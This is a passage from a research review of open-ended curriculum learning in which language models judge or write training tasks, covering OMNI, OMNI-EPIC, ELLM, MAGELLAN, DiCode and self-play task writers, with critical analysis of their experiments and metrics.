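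The Crafter prompt also gave GPT-3 a strong hint. Its worked examples label repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting, and all the boring tasks in this experiment were repeats. To match the oracle, GPT-3 had to apply the same pattern to other materials, for example by treating "collect 4 coal" as a repeat of "collect coal". That requires some generalization, but the prompt already included the harder judgement that repetition is boring.

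Another of Zhang and colleagues' controls suggests that filtering the tasks required little judgement. Instead of consulting GPT-3, they compared tasks using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. This method measures only how similar tasks are, not whether they are worthwhile. It still performed about as well as OMNI when the boring tasks were only repeats, which is unsurprising because "collect wood" and "collect 2 wood" are almost the same sentence.

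This weakens the argument that Crafter needed a language model's understanding of interestingness, though it doesn't make the language model unnecessary in general. The published code from Zhang and colleagues includes a version of Crafter with compound tasks that each join several tasks. Combining two mastered skills may add nothing to a curriculum or may be useful practice in planning, and it is hard to tell which from the similarity of two sentences. A judge that can consider what the task involves should be better at telling the difference.

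A curriculum can do better than the oracle, because the oracle's labels are only the researchers' best guess about what will help. In one experiment, OMNI slightly outperformed it.

### Collecting wood and gathering wood

That experiment produced the clearest case of the language model misjudging an agent's needs. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms to the Crafter tasks, so the pool contained both "collect wood" and "gather wood", which mean the same thing. Once the agent could collect wood, GPT-3 rejected "gather wood" as a duplicate.

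This judgement is right for an English speaker, but the agent received each task as a code, with no indication that the codes for "collect" and "gather" meant the same thing. It had to learn this from the rewards it got when attempting the second task. An agent could reliably chop down trees when told to collect wood and still fail when told to gather it.

Because of GPT-3's mistake, OMNI learned 307 tasks in this version, about a fifth fewer than the oracle's 389. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to explain that the agent didn't understand the synonyms, OMNI learned 393 tasks, which closed the gap. Its lead of four tasks over the oracle is too small to mean much.

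The mistake came from a false assumption about the learner. GPT-3 interpreted the words and the game correctly, and its standard for repetition would have suited a human player. Its answers also improved when it was given a better description of the agent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber criticise OMNI for this kind of mismatch between human and machine learners.

The synonym experiment supports their objection but also suggests a limited reply. A language model can take account of an unfamiliar kind of learner if the prompt describes the relevant way that learner differs from a human. But someone has to know what that difference is. Zhang and colleagues had added the synonyms themselves and could see why they caused trouble. In a larger system, the agent might lack knowledge so obvious to people that nobody thinks to mention it.

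OMNI would have trouble discovering such a mistake by itself. If the language model wrongly calls a task boring, the task's training time falls by a factor of up to a thousand. The agent then gets too little practice for its success rate to change, and the lack of learning progress lowers the task's weight further. Wrongly calling a task interesting wastes some training time, but the task's weight falls if the agent makes no progress on it.

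OMNI periodically tests the agent on every task, including those it has marked as boring. These tests could reveal that an agent with a 90% success rate at "collect wood" almost never succeeds at "gather wood". But a low success rate alone doesn't show that the judge was wrong, because an agent that has just learned to collect one piece of wood may also fail to collect ten. To tell a hidden gap in the agent's knowledge from a harder version of a known skill, the system might have to train the agent on the task and see how quickly it improves, and the filter is meant to save that training time. Occasionally training on rejected tasks could be a reasonable compromise, though Zhang and colleagues' experiment addressed the problem by changing the prompt.

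Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt how well a language model could distinguish promising directions from dead ends in domains that people haven't explored. A model can draw on a great deal of human writing about cooking or Minecraft, but in an unexplored domain it has no comparable record of what turned out to be useful. None of OMNI's environments tests this, because kitchens are familiar and Crafter follows the logic of Minecraft. The synonym result comes from a familiar setting, so the judge can go wrong even when the subject matter is well documented.

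### An independent reproduction

Sullivan and colleagues reimplemented OMNI for a software library of curriculum methods and ran it on Crafter. They kept Zhang and colleagues' training code but replaced its curriculum with their own version. They trained agents for 10 million steps and measured success on each of the 105 learnable tasks over four episodes at a time. The success rates matched those of the original implementation throughout training, both for OMNI and for learning progress alone. Agents trained with random sampling did barely better than a random policy, which agrees with the very low count for uniform sampling in the original experiment.

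The match is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one implementation. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the judgements, because the tasks were the same and the original code includes GPT-3's saved answers.

Sullivan and colleagues also tested whether the filter helps a different curriculum, Sampling for Learnability. It scores each task as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on that task. A task with a 50% success rate gets the highest score, 0.25, while a task that the agent always or never completes gets zero. In Crafter, this curriculum worked significantly better than learning progress. The researchers expected OMNI's filter to improve it further, but the filter helped neither the version that sampled all tasks in proportion to their scores nor the version that sampled only the highest-scoring tasks.

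Their paper doesn't establish why, but the filter may have had less to add under p(1 − p) because that rule stopped training on mastered repeats without it. The p(1 − p) score drops to zero as soon as the measured success rate reaches 100%. The learning-progress score falls more slowly, taking about ten tests to reach 0.15 after an agent suddenly masters a task. Tests in Sullivan and colleagues' runs were 819,200 steps apart, so 10 million steps allowed only about twelve. Under learning progress, a repeat that the agent mastered early could therefore take up training time for most of the run unless the language model removed it.

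If this explanation is right, part of OMNI's advantage in Crafter came from compensating for a slow measure of learnability. The filter still helped the curriculum that Zhang and colleagues combined it with, but the gain from 55 tasks to 82 would then be a poor estimate of what a judgement of interestingness would add to other curricula.

Sullivan and colleagues report this test in supplementary material, which they say did not necessarily go through peer review. They measure the average success rate over all tasks, and repeats make up 90 of the 105 learnable ones. A filter that moved training from the repeats to a few difficult new skills would barely raise this average, so the average doesn't show whether the filter helped agents learn more of the 15 interesting tasks.

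Crafter may also be unusually favourable to curriculum methods. Sullivan and colleagues point out that mastering one task there often gives the agent the tools and knowledge to start learning the next immediately. They suspect that this progression exaggerates the methods' strengths. In their other environments, most of the methods performed poorly, and none gave a noticeable lasting improvement over random sampling in NetHack, a dungeon game, or Neural MMO, a simulated world with many agents.

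The age of the judges is another reason for caution about the exact numbers. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, and there seems to be no published repeat of these experiments with a recent model. A newer model might recognize without help that an agent that sees only codes can't understand synonyms, or it might assume, as GPT-3 did, that the agent can, since the original prompt gave no reason to doubt it. Repeating the training would not take much compute, since Sullivan and colleagues report that a single Crafter run took 14 hours on one consumer graphics card.

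They didn't try OMNI outside Crafter, because the curriculum in their other environments had to choose among levels. A language model can't tell from the seed of a Procgen level whether the level is interesting, and they saw no obvious way to describe arbitrary levels in words. Crafter avoids this problem because its tasks have names, such as "collect coal", and the game generates the maps. The language model therefore influences which tasks the agent is rewarded for, but not where the coal is.

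## OMNI-EPIC: a language model writes whole environments

In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 invented the tasks, but the kitchen came from an existing simulator. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models write the surroundings too. For each new task, a model writes a program that builds a small world, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt is over. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both projects, and OMNI-EPIC still asks a language model which tasks are interesting. But the model now has more influence over training, because its program also determines what varies between attempts at a task.

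### One bridge through the loop

The learner is R2D2, the Star Wars robot, simulated in the PyBullet physics simulator. It can drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. It sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and senses the positions and speeds of its joints. It can push objects but can't pick them up.

For each task, OMNI-EPIC's archive stores a description, a program and a record of whether an agent solved it. The archive starts with three tasks: crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climbing a staircase and kicking a ball into a goal. Early in one run, the system added a bridge whose segments move up and down. After an agent learned to cross it, the system generated a bridge with both gaps and moving segments.

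To produce a new task, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five solved and five failed. Like one of OMNI's controls, it measures similarity with embeddings, but it computes them from each task's code as well as its description. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks rather than varied ones so that the next task can build on them.

Claude 3 Opus, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, reads the retrieved tasks and proposes a new one in words. Here it combined the bridge with gaps and the bridge with moving segments. In the new task, the two platforms are 25 metres apart, with six coloured segments between them. The segments are 3 metres long, have one-metre gaps between them, and rise and fall by a metre every two seconds.

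Claude 3 Opus then turns the description into Python. One function puts everything in its starting place and another moves the segments at each step. Others calculate the reward, end the episode and check for success. The robot earns a point for every step it spends on the bridge or a platform, loses a point for every step it spends elsewhere, and earns more the faster it approaches the far side. The episode ends if the robot falls. If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times. If the code still fails, the system drops the task and generates another.

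Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the finished task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the system discards it. Claude was already supposed to propose something interesting, but it saw only a small part of the archive and might have repeated a task it hadn't seen. Faldor and colleagues compare these two steps to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see if it is new.

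An agent then trains on the task for two million steps with DreamerV3, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training takes about an hour on two graphics cards. The agent starts with a copy of the policy from the most similar solved task, in this case the bridge with moving segments. It learned to cross the combined bridge, so the task went into the archive as solved.

If an agent fails, a language model revises the environment, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the agent tries again. The experiments allowed one revision before the task went into the archive as failed. In the same run, an agent failed to get through a field of rocks and trees, and the system produced an easier version. Faldor and colleagues describe the new version as having fewer obstacles, but their published code cuts the number only from ten to nine. The new version also placed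 the obstacles in a regular grid and no longer ended the episode when the agent touched one, and these changes probably helped more.

### Interesting and learnable

Under GPT-4o's prompt, a task is interesting if it meets any one of five criteria: it is novel compared with the old tasks, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy for the robot, or useful according to humans. This standard is much looser than OMNI's, which required a task to be both novel and worth learning. A minor variation of a learned task, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to filter out, could pass here just by being useful.

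In the run that produced the combined bridge, GPT-4o rejected one task, while agents solved 16 and failed at 6. Claude's proposals therefore shaped the curriculum much more than GPT-4o's veto did.

OMNI measured an agent's success rates to find out which tasks it could learn. OMNI-EPIC has the language model estimate this from the solved and failed tasks in its prompt, in addition to judging which tasks are interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a language model has no special insight into what a machine can learn next, and this objection therefore applies to more of OMNI-EPIC than of OMNI.

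Faldor and colleagues tested how much the guess depends on the examples by changing what the model saw. With the full system, agents solved 16 tasks. When the researchers chose the examples at random instead of by similarity, agents solved 5. When they left out the failed tasks, agents solved 7, and the model kept proposing tasks similar to ones agents had already failed. When they removed the instructions about learnability, agents solved none.

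These are single runs, so the exact numbers mean little, but the drops are large. The last comparison changed more than learnability, though, because its prompt also included a request for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which probably made the tasks harder.

Inheriting a policy also seemed to help. Over five repeats with 25 tasks each, agents that inherited policies solved a median of 63.2% of the tasks, against 36.8% for agents that started from scratch. The confidence intervals overlap (42.1–69.5% and 31.6–53.7%). The comparison is also biased towards inheritance, because both groups trained on tasks that the system had chosen based on the successes and failures of agents with inherited policies.

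### Checking success with code

Faldor and colleagues first tried to judge whether an agent had completed a task by showing snapshots of the robot to models that can interpret images, but the models weren't accurate enough. They instead had the language model write a success check as code, as in OMNI's kitchen. This limits the tasks to those that code can easily assess. It would be hard, for example, to write code that judges whether a pile of boxes resembles an elephant.

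The success check is separate from the reward function, which gives the agent frequent feedback during training. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is harder to exploit because the agent doesn't train on it. That is true, but the same model writes both functions from the same description, so it can make the same mistake in both.

In one example from OMNI-EPIC's published code, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone, but the success check measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's. A robot that drives there and leaves the cube behind would pass. The reward term meant to encourage pushing the cube uses the same wrong distance, so training would encourage this behaviour.

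Other checks also differ from the descriptions:

- In a game of dodging balls, the description requires the robot to survive for 60 seconds, but the code only requires 16.
- In another task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall. The check passes if the robot touches any part of the wall, including the bottom.
- The check for the combined bridge is too strict. The description only requires the robot to reach the far platform, which is 3 metres wide, but the code requires it to be within 25 centimetres of the centre. The model seems to have used the platform's thickness where it needed the width.

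If an agent exploited the mistake in the cube task, that would be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the reward would be wrong. A system that writes its own rewards can therefore teach an agent the wrong goal even if it varies the levels well.

To test how reliable the checks were, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot along with the task descriptions and asked whether it had completed each task. The answers agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people answered yes. In the run with 16 solved and 6 failed tasks, a viewer who always answered yes would have agreed with the checks on 16 of 22 tasks, also 72.7%. The match may well be a coincidence, but it shows that viewers could reach this level of agreement without distinguishing success from failure well. At the very least, the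 archive's "solved" and "failed" labels contain a fair number of errors, and the language model uses these labels to decide what to propose next.

### Two hundred tasks without a robot

Training an agent on every task is slow, so for their longest run Faldor and colleagues skipped training and assumed agents would solve every task. The system went through 200 iterations, not counting tasks whose code never ran. The tasks included kicking balls past moving obstacles, delivering objects to containers and crossing varied terrain. Some tasks shared a goal but differed in their surroundings. The robot had to retrieve an object outdoors in one task, from connected rooms in another, and from a building with two levels joined by a ramp in a third. Other versions changed the number of objects or the time limit.

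The run shows what language models propose when no agent has to learn the tasks, but some of the tasks are beyond this robot. The prompt for proposing tasks rules out anything that requires picking up or carrying objects, yet the run includes a task to bring back a ball that is too heavy to push the whole way, and another to set and clear tables in a busy restaurant. The system counted these tasks as solved and could build on them. With real training, agents would probably have failed at them, and later proposals might have been easier.

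The programs can also be simpler than the descriptions. In a task about cleaning up a construction site, the robot has to pick up bricks, metal and planks while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. In the code, the excavator is a sphere that moves in a circle, and touching a piece of debris counts as picking it up.

Faldor and colleagues point out that nothing moves by itself in the three starting tasks, while many later tasks have moving platforms, buttons and levers. The later tasks are less novel than this suggests, because the prompts also contained hand-picked examples of environment code, including a boat that crosses lava when the robot presses a button and a door that opens with a lever.

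To measure diversity, the OMNI-EPIC paper computed an embedding for each task, reduced it to two numbers and placed the task on a 50-by-50 grid. The score, called cell coverage, is the number of squares that contain at least one task. OMNI-EPIC covered significantly more squares than either a version with no archive or a version that neither asked for interesting tasks nor used GPT-4o's veto.

Each version had only three long runs. With so few, the exact form of the paper's statistical test (the Mann–Whitney U test) could not give a p-value below 0.05, even if every OMNI-EPIC run beat every run of a control, because that result is one of 20 equally likely ways to rank two groups of three. The reported significance therefore probably comes from an approximation. In the short runs with training, the differences in coverage were in the same direction but were not always significant.

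Coverage also depends on which differences between tasks the embedding captures. Adding a new kind of object changes much of a task's description and code, while moving a target by five metres may change only one number. Moving the target would probably leave the task in the same square, even if it greatly affected what an agent learned. Faldor and colleagues didn't test this, but the measure is better suited to detecting new themes than new positions.

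### ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI

A system could generate many different tasks without its agents learning any of them. Enhanced POET therefore introduced ANNECS, the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved". An environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when the system creates it and an agent eventually solves it.

Despite its name, ANNECS doesn't measure how novel an environment is, and an endless series of slightly wider gaps could keep it rising. Faldor and colleagues therefore propose ANNECS-OMNI, which adds a third condition, that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with the tasks agents have already solved.

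Suppose a system creates 30 environments, 20 of them suitably difficult, and agents eventually solve 15 of those 20. The system's ANNECS score is 15. If the language model rates 9 of those 15 as interesting, the system's ANNECS-OMNI score is 9.

In five short runs of each version, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both controls on both measures. Its two scores were the same, so the language model classified every solved task as interesting. Faldor and colleagues take this as evidence that all the tasks their agents learned were interesting.

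But the result is partly circular. OMNI-EPIC already uses one language model to propose tasks meant to be interesting and another to discard any that seem boring, so a third judgement of the same kind has little left to reject. If language models share a blind spot about what is worth learning, the score will have it too. One of the controls received no such guidance, which put it at a disadvantage on a test based on the same standard. An independent score would need people to rate the tasks, but participants in the user study only judged whether the robot had succeeded.

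The lead on plain ANNECS is better evidence because that count doesn't involve a judgement of interestingness, though it still relies on the coded success checks. The lead suggests that the archive and the request for interesting tasks also helped the system produce tasks that agents could solve.

ANNECS-OMNI kept rising throughout the runs, which Faldor and colleagues call a new high point for open-ended algorithms. However, each run had only around 25 tasks, and the share of attempted tasks that agents learned fell over time. The researchers interpret this fall as a sign that the tasks were getting harder, as they should. It could equally mean that the language model was getting worse at judging what the agents could manage. Longer runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

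### One specialist per task

Each OMNI-EPIC agent trains for a single task. It starts from a policy trained on a related task, but nothing requires it to stay good at that earlier task. A run therefore produces a collection of specialists, much as POET does. Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence of generalization across tasks, since that wasn't the aim of the paper.

Faldor and colleagues expect that a single agent could learn from all the tasks. In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team showed that a large model trained on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks can handle new tasks of the same general kind. Faldor and colleagues argue that the main difficulties are generating such a set and putting it in a useful order, and that OMNI-EPIC addresses both. But their laboratory couldn't afford to train the agent, so they haven't tested this prediction.

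This gap matters for proxy goals. Nobody has published a test of OMNI-EPIC's specialists like the one with the moved coin in CoinRun, so we don't know which goals they learned. Brown and Young's agents carried preferences over from one stage of training to the next, so the agent on the combined bridge may have inherited habits as well as skills.

The experiments also used only one simulator, PyBullet, so the programs can so far create only what it supports. Faldor and colleagues hope for a system that can create any learning environment a computer can run, and they note that Python is in principle general enough. The researchers also trained a four-legged robot on some of the generated tasks, so the method isn't limited to R2D2.

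It is also unclear how novel the environments are. Language models are trained on text about many games and simulations, so Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that some of the environments resemble ones in the training data. They searched online and didn't find the same environments, and they argue that familiar ones would still be useful for training.

A follow-up from two members of the team suggests that variety isn't enough. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) observe that systems that generate environments as code often discover isolated behaviours without sustaining progress from one to the next.

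### What changes between attempts

An agent attempts its task many times during training, and the program determines what changes between attempts. The published code varies a lot in what it changes, as these examples from the run with the combined bridge show.

| Task | Fixed in every episode | Changes between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge with gaps and moving segments | Layout, starting point and timing of the segments | Nothing |
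| Reach a target past five moving obstacles | Target 20 metres ahead, and the paths and timing of the obstacles | Nothing |
| Kick a ball past obstacles into a goal | Goal and obstacles | Ball's sideways position, by up to 2 metres either way |
| Push a cube into a zone | Robot's starting point | Positions of the cube and the zone |
| Dodge flying balls | Arena and robot's starting point | Where the balls appear and which way they fly |

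The second task is less varied than it looks. Its five obstacles all move in different ways, but their movements restart identically in every episode, and the target is always straight ahead. The cube task has simpler scenery but much more variation, since the robot can't rely on the cube or the zone being in a particular place.

The prompts leave this largely to chance. For tasks that involve objects, Claude is instructed to specify where the objects are relative to the robot, which if anything encourages fixed positions. Neither the instructions for proposing a task nor those for writing its code call for positions to change between episodes. Some of the examples supplied with the prompts do include such changes, which a model may or may not copy. In the lava task, for instance, the boat and the target zone start in random places.

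Some of the randomness also occurs only once. In the original field of rocks and trees, the program scatters the obstacles at random when it first builds the world, but the function that starts a new episode only moves the robot back. Unless the training software rebuilds the world, the agent meets the same obstacles in every episode.

Faldor and colleagues describe the varied colours of the environments as a form of domain randomization, because an agent trained with one set of colours may perform badly with another. But the published programs set the colours of objects as constants, so colours vary between tasks, not between episodes of the same task. A specialist sees only the colours of its own task and those its inherited policy trained on. Colours also repeat between tasks. Eight of the published environments from this run have a single ball, box or cube for the robot to kick or push,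 and it is red in all eight.

A fixed target is especially odd in one search-and-rescue task from the longest run. The robot enters a two-storey building with eight rooms, closed doors and furniture. A box representing a person is in an upstairs room. The robot has ten minutes to explore the building systematically, find the person, attach a virtual tether and bring them back to within 2 metres of the entrance. It earns a small reward for exploring new areas, a moderate one for finding the person and a large one for completing the rescue.

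The description specifies a fixed layout and includes the sentence "Its location is fixed for now" about the person. An agent could therefore succeed by learning one route, without learning to search. The words "for now" suggest a later version with the person somewhere else, but OMNI-EPIC has no step to schedule one. For that version to be added, the system would have to retrieve the description from the archive, Claude would have to propose moving the person as a new task, and GPT-4o would have to judge the result interesting compared with the original.

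## Other systems in which a language model chooses what to learn next

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a language model to judge whether a task is interesting. Other systems use one to judge what a sensible person would do next, whether a task differs from those in a stored record, where the agent is about to improve, or what would give the agent trouble. The systems also differ in what they tell the model about the agent. Most give it only scores such as success rates, some give it a description of the agent's surroundings, and a few give it an account of what the agent did. This information limits which of the agent's mistakes the model can detect.

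### Goals a person would find sensible

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) appeared a few months before OMNI. It introduced ELLM, a method for teaching agents useful behaviour in worlds that offer no reward. Du, Watkins and colleagues considered novelty alone a poor guide, so ELLM prompts a language model for goals at every step and rewards the agent for achieving any of them.

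In Crafter, the prompt lists the verbs the agent can use, describes its current situation and includes the question "What do you do?" Codex, an OpenAI model, then suggests goals. After each action, the system writes a short caption of what happened and measures the similarity between the caption's embedding and that of each goal. If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that score as its reward. The system rewards each goal only once per episode to prevent the agent from collecting rewards by repeating itself.

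Du and colleagues added pointless actions to the game Crafter, such as trying to eat a zombie, so that common sense would matter. By their count, 64.9% of Codex's suggestions were sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game. ELLM's agents reached about six of the game's built-in achievements per episode. Agents that pursued only novelty averaged fewer than three, and agents given all the sensible goals by an oracle reached nine.

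Codex is given the agent's current situation but no record of what the agent can do. It also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never earned a reward for making one. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. One remedy they suggest is to include the agent's past achievements in the prompt, as OMNI does.

To test whether this exploration was useful, the researchers chose seven Crafter tasks, each with its own reward. Training the same agents further on these tasks worked badly, so the researchers trained new agents and let the old ones choose half of the new agents' exploratory actions. When the old agents had been trained with ELLM, the new agents had some success on all seven tasks, which no other method achieved, though results varied widely between runs. In Housekeep, a simulation of tidying rooms, the researchers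 asked the language model whether each object belonged in each place. ELLM beat the other methods in three of four rooms before any training on the real reward. It did best in the two rooms where the language model was most accurate at recognizing correct places.

### Novelty compared with a record

A model that sees only the present situation can't tell whether a goal is new. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) builds on Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the states it reaches and returns to them to explore further. The original used hand-written rules to decide where to return. *Intelligent Go-Explore* instead shows a language model the saved states and asks it to pick the most promising one, choose actions from there, and decide whether each resulting state is "interestingly new". The model therefore judges the novelty of states rather than tasks.

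In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks to probe what another, the "subject", can do. The scientist is given a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, writes a new family of tasks as Python code, and adjusts the difficulty after checking how easily the subject solves them. It then compares the new family with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed this filter. They ranged from logic puzzles to legal interpretation, and some exposed odd failures, such as getting three arithmetic operations in a row wrong.

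At the end of the run, about a fifth of new proposals still passed. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that more of GPT-4o's capabilities remained to be found, but a lenient judge would produce the same figure. The subject model doesn't train on the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether they would be good to learn from, although the researchers suggest training on them as a future use.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a more recent system that uses such tasks to develop new models. AC/DC maintains an archive of tasks alongside a population of small language models. It creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones, sometimes with random changes, and keeps models that solve tasks the better-scoring models can't. The tasks help determine which models it keeps, but no model trains on them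 directly.

The system gives the scientist model an existing task and three random others, then asks for a harder version, an easier version or a new variant of the first task, depending on how many of the current models passed it. A judge compares the proposal with the three most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is new enough. The scientist also attempts its own task to expose mistakes, and the system discards tasks that no model can solve. Pass rates affect only the kind of task requested, not the judgement of novelty.

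After 50 generations, the researchers selected groups of models and tested them on eight standard benchmarks in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A question counted as covered if at least one model in the group answered it correctly. Across four families of base models, groups of eight improved coverage by an average of 10.19% over a much larger model. This comparison favours the groups, because the large model had only one attempt at each question. The advantage shrank to 2.04% against one small model with eight attempts. When the group was limited to a single answer, it was 1.05% ahead of the small model and 0.25% behind the large one.

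The novelty judge contributed little to these results. Removing it lowered the coverage of a group of eight by at most 1.19%, whereas Dai and colleagues found that changing the tasks during the run gave a 3.62% advantage over using a fixed set of generated tasks. Updating the tasks apparently mattered more than rejecting some of them. GPT-4o's veto also played only a small part in OMNI-EPIC.

### Predicting where the agent will improve

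OMNI measures learning progress by repeatedly testing the agent on every task in the pool, which takes too much computation with tens of thousands of tasks. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict the results of such tests.

The agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5, which acts in a text-based game. The predictor starts as a copy of the same model. It reads a goal, and a small extra network turns its internal representation of the goal into an estimated probability of success, C. The predictor learns from a list of recent goals and whether the agent achieved them. MAGELLAN also saves earlier versions of the predictor and compares them with the current one:

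learning progress on goal g = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

If the current predictor estimates a 60% chance of success and the earlier one estimated 20%, the score is 0.4. The agent practises goals in proportion to their scores, except for some it picks at random. Goals with similar meanings come to have similar representations, so a success on one goal changes the estimate for others, including goals the agent has never tried.

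Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a game in which the agent can pick up objects and grow plants, herbivores and carnivores, with each stage depending on the one before. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something necessary, and only about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. Within 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN's agents reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Agents under a curriculum that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores. A third curriculum, which used groups of goals the researchers had defined by hand, worked faster than MAGELLAN because it could rule out all the impossible goals together.

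The language model could not group the goals using only what it had learned from text. Before training, its representations did not discernibly separate the goals, and results were poor when the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network. The language model had to learn from the agent's successes and failures which goals belonged together. MAGELLAN partly answers Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection to language models as judges of learnability, because it bases its estimates on data about the learner itself.

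MAGELLAN's predicted success rates for goals left out of training were off by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN's error was larger for carnivore goals, at 0.30. The new goals came from the same game and the same categories as the training goals, so this was a fairly easy test of generalization.

MAGELLAN doesn't measure whether progress on a goal is worthwhile, so repeats like Crafter's extra wood tasks could still score highly. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using a language model to estimate how much practice on a task would help with other tasks. The model also estimates whether training directly on a task that the agent rarely completes would be useful. Its input describes the tasks, the learner and the training setup, and the curriculum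 combines its estimates with measured learning progress.

When the aim was to learn a single task, this method made substantial progress on some targets where using learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across the full set of tasks, the gains were modest for a learner limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as subroutines. Here "worth learning" means useful for later tasks, which is more definite than its meaning in OMNI. The description of the learner could also help prevent mistakes like GPT-3's rejection of "gather wood".

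### Aiming at weak points

Some systems write new training environments in response to an agent's failures. *EnvGen* (2024) used a language model to write configurations for the games Crafter and Heist. After training an agent in these environments, the researchers tested it in the original games and asked the model for new configurations that would exercise the agent's weaker skills. This worked better than training the agent for longer in the original games.

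In DiCode, a follow-up to OMNI-EPIC by Mitsides and colleagues, the language model writes code instead of filling in a configuration. DiCode trains a single agent to play Craftax, a game like Crafter with dungeon floors below the surface. The agent does a fifth of its training in the normal game and the rest in worlds written by Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model.

To create a world, the system picks an earlier one that the agent completes at least half the time and whose existing variations, if any, the agent completes less than a quarter of the time. Qwen reads a description of the chosen world, the agent's success rate there, and the agent's success rates for individual achievements in the normal game, then writes a new variation. One early world helped the agent make iron armour by providing workstations and extra resources. Once the agent did well there, Qwen wrote a version with a harder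 goal and without these aids. The programs for these worlds generate a new layout for every episode, unlike OMNI-EPIC's program for the combined bridge.

After two billion steps of training, Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents in 1,024 unseen worlds from the normal game. DiCode's agents earned an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training without a curriculum. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which agents trained by the other methods never did.

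When Qwen could choose only the goal, not the world, the average return was 42.82. So in Craftax, choosing tasks helped little unless the model could also change the conditions in which the agent attempted them. In another test, Qwen saw neither the earlier world nor any of the agent's results, and the return fell to 41.12, about the same as with ordinary training. This test removed two kinds of information at once, so it doesn't show how much the success rates alone contributed.

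Success rates can also mislead the model. Craftax rewards easy things such as gathering resources and eating, and Mitsides and colleagues explain that an agent can collect these rewards and ignore the goal of a generated world. Qwen then receives a low success rate, just as it would if the world were too hard. They therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the normal game.

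DiCode favours worlds with a high p(1 − p) score, where p is the success rate. Sullivan and colleagues tried the same score in Crafter. The score peaks at a success rate of 50%, so a world whose outcome depends on luck could score near the maximum indefinitely and keep taking up training time, as in the noisy-television problem. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a measure of learning progress, which would be zero for such a world.

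### Training the task writer

In self-play for language models, the model that writes the tasks also learns, whereas in the systems described so far it stays the same. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a single model write coding problems and solve them. Running the code provides the correct answers, and the model earns a reward for writing problems that should help it improve. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that the model's skills transferred well to mathematics, although it trained only on coding problems.

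Many systems reward the task writer for hitting a target success rate. *GenEnv* (2025) does this for a model that writes environments, with the formula

reward = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

where p is the agent's success rate on a batch of variations of a task, and β controls how fast the reward falls away from 50%. If the agent solves five of ten variations, the reward reaches its maximum of 1. The system doesn't update the task writer on batches with success rates below 40% or above 60%. *COvolve* (2026) instead sets one language model to write environments and another to write policies, and makes them opponents. The success rate is the score, so the environment writer benefits from finding situations in which the policies fail.

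A target of 50% controls difficulty but doesn't require variety. A task writer could meet it with endless versions of the same problem, if they were hard enough. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of problems stagnated early in this kind of training, at about the point where the solver stopped improving in earlier work. Standard measures of diversity didn't detect this stagnation. *R-Diverse* (2026) addresses a related "diversity illusion", in which problems look different but repeat the same underlying exercise. The solver's success rate stayed near 50% with the paper's countermeasures in place, so a system can promote variety while still controlling difficulty.

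The language model itself may partly cause the tendency towards repetition. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that, without outside correction, a task writer will favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Zhang and colleagues propose continuing to ask people, which would provide some outside correction as long as those people noticed what was missing.

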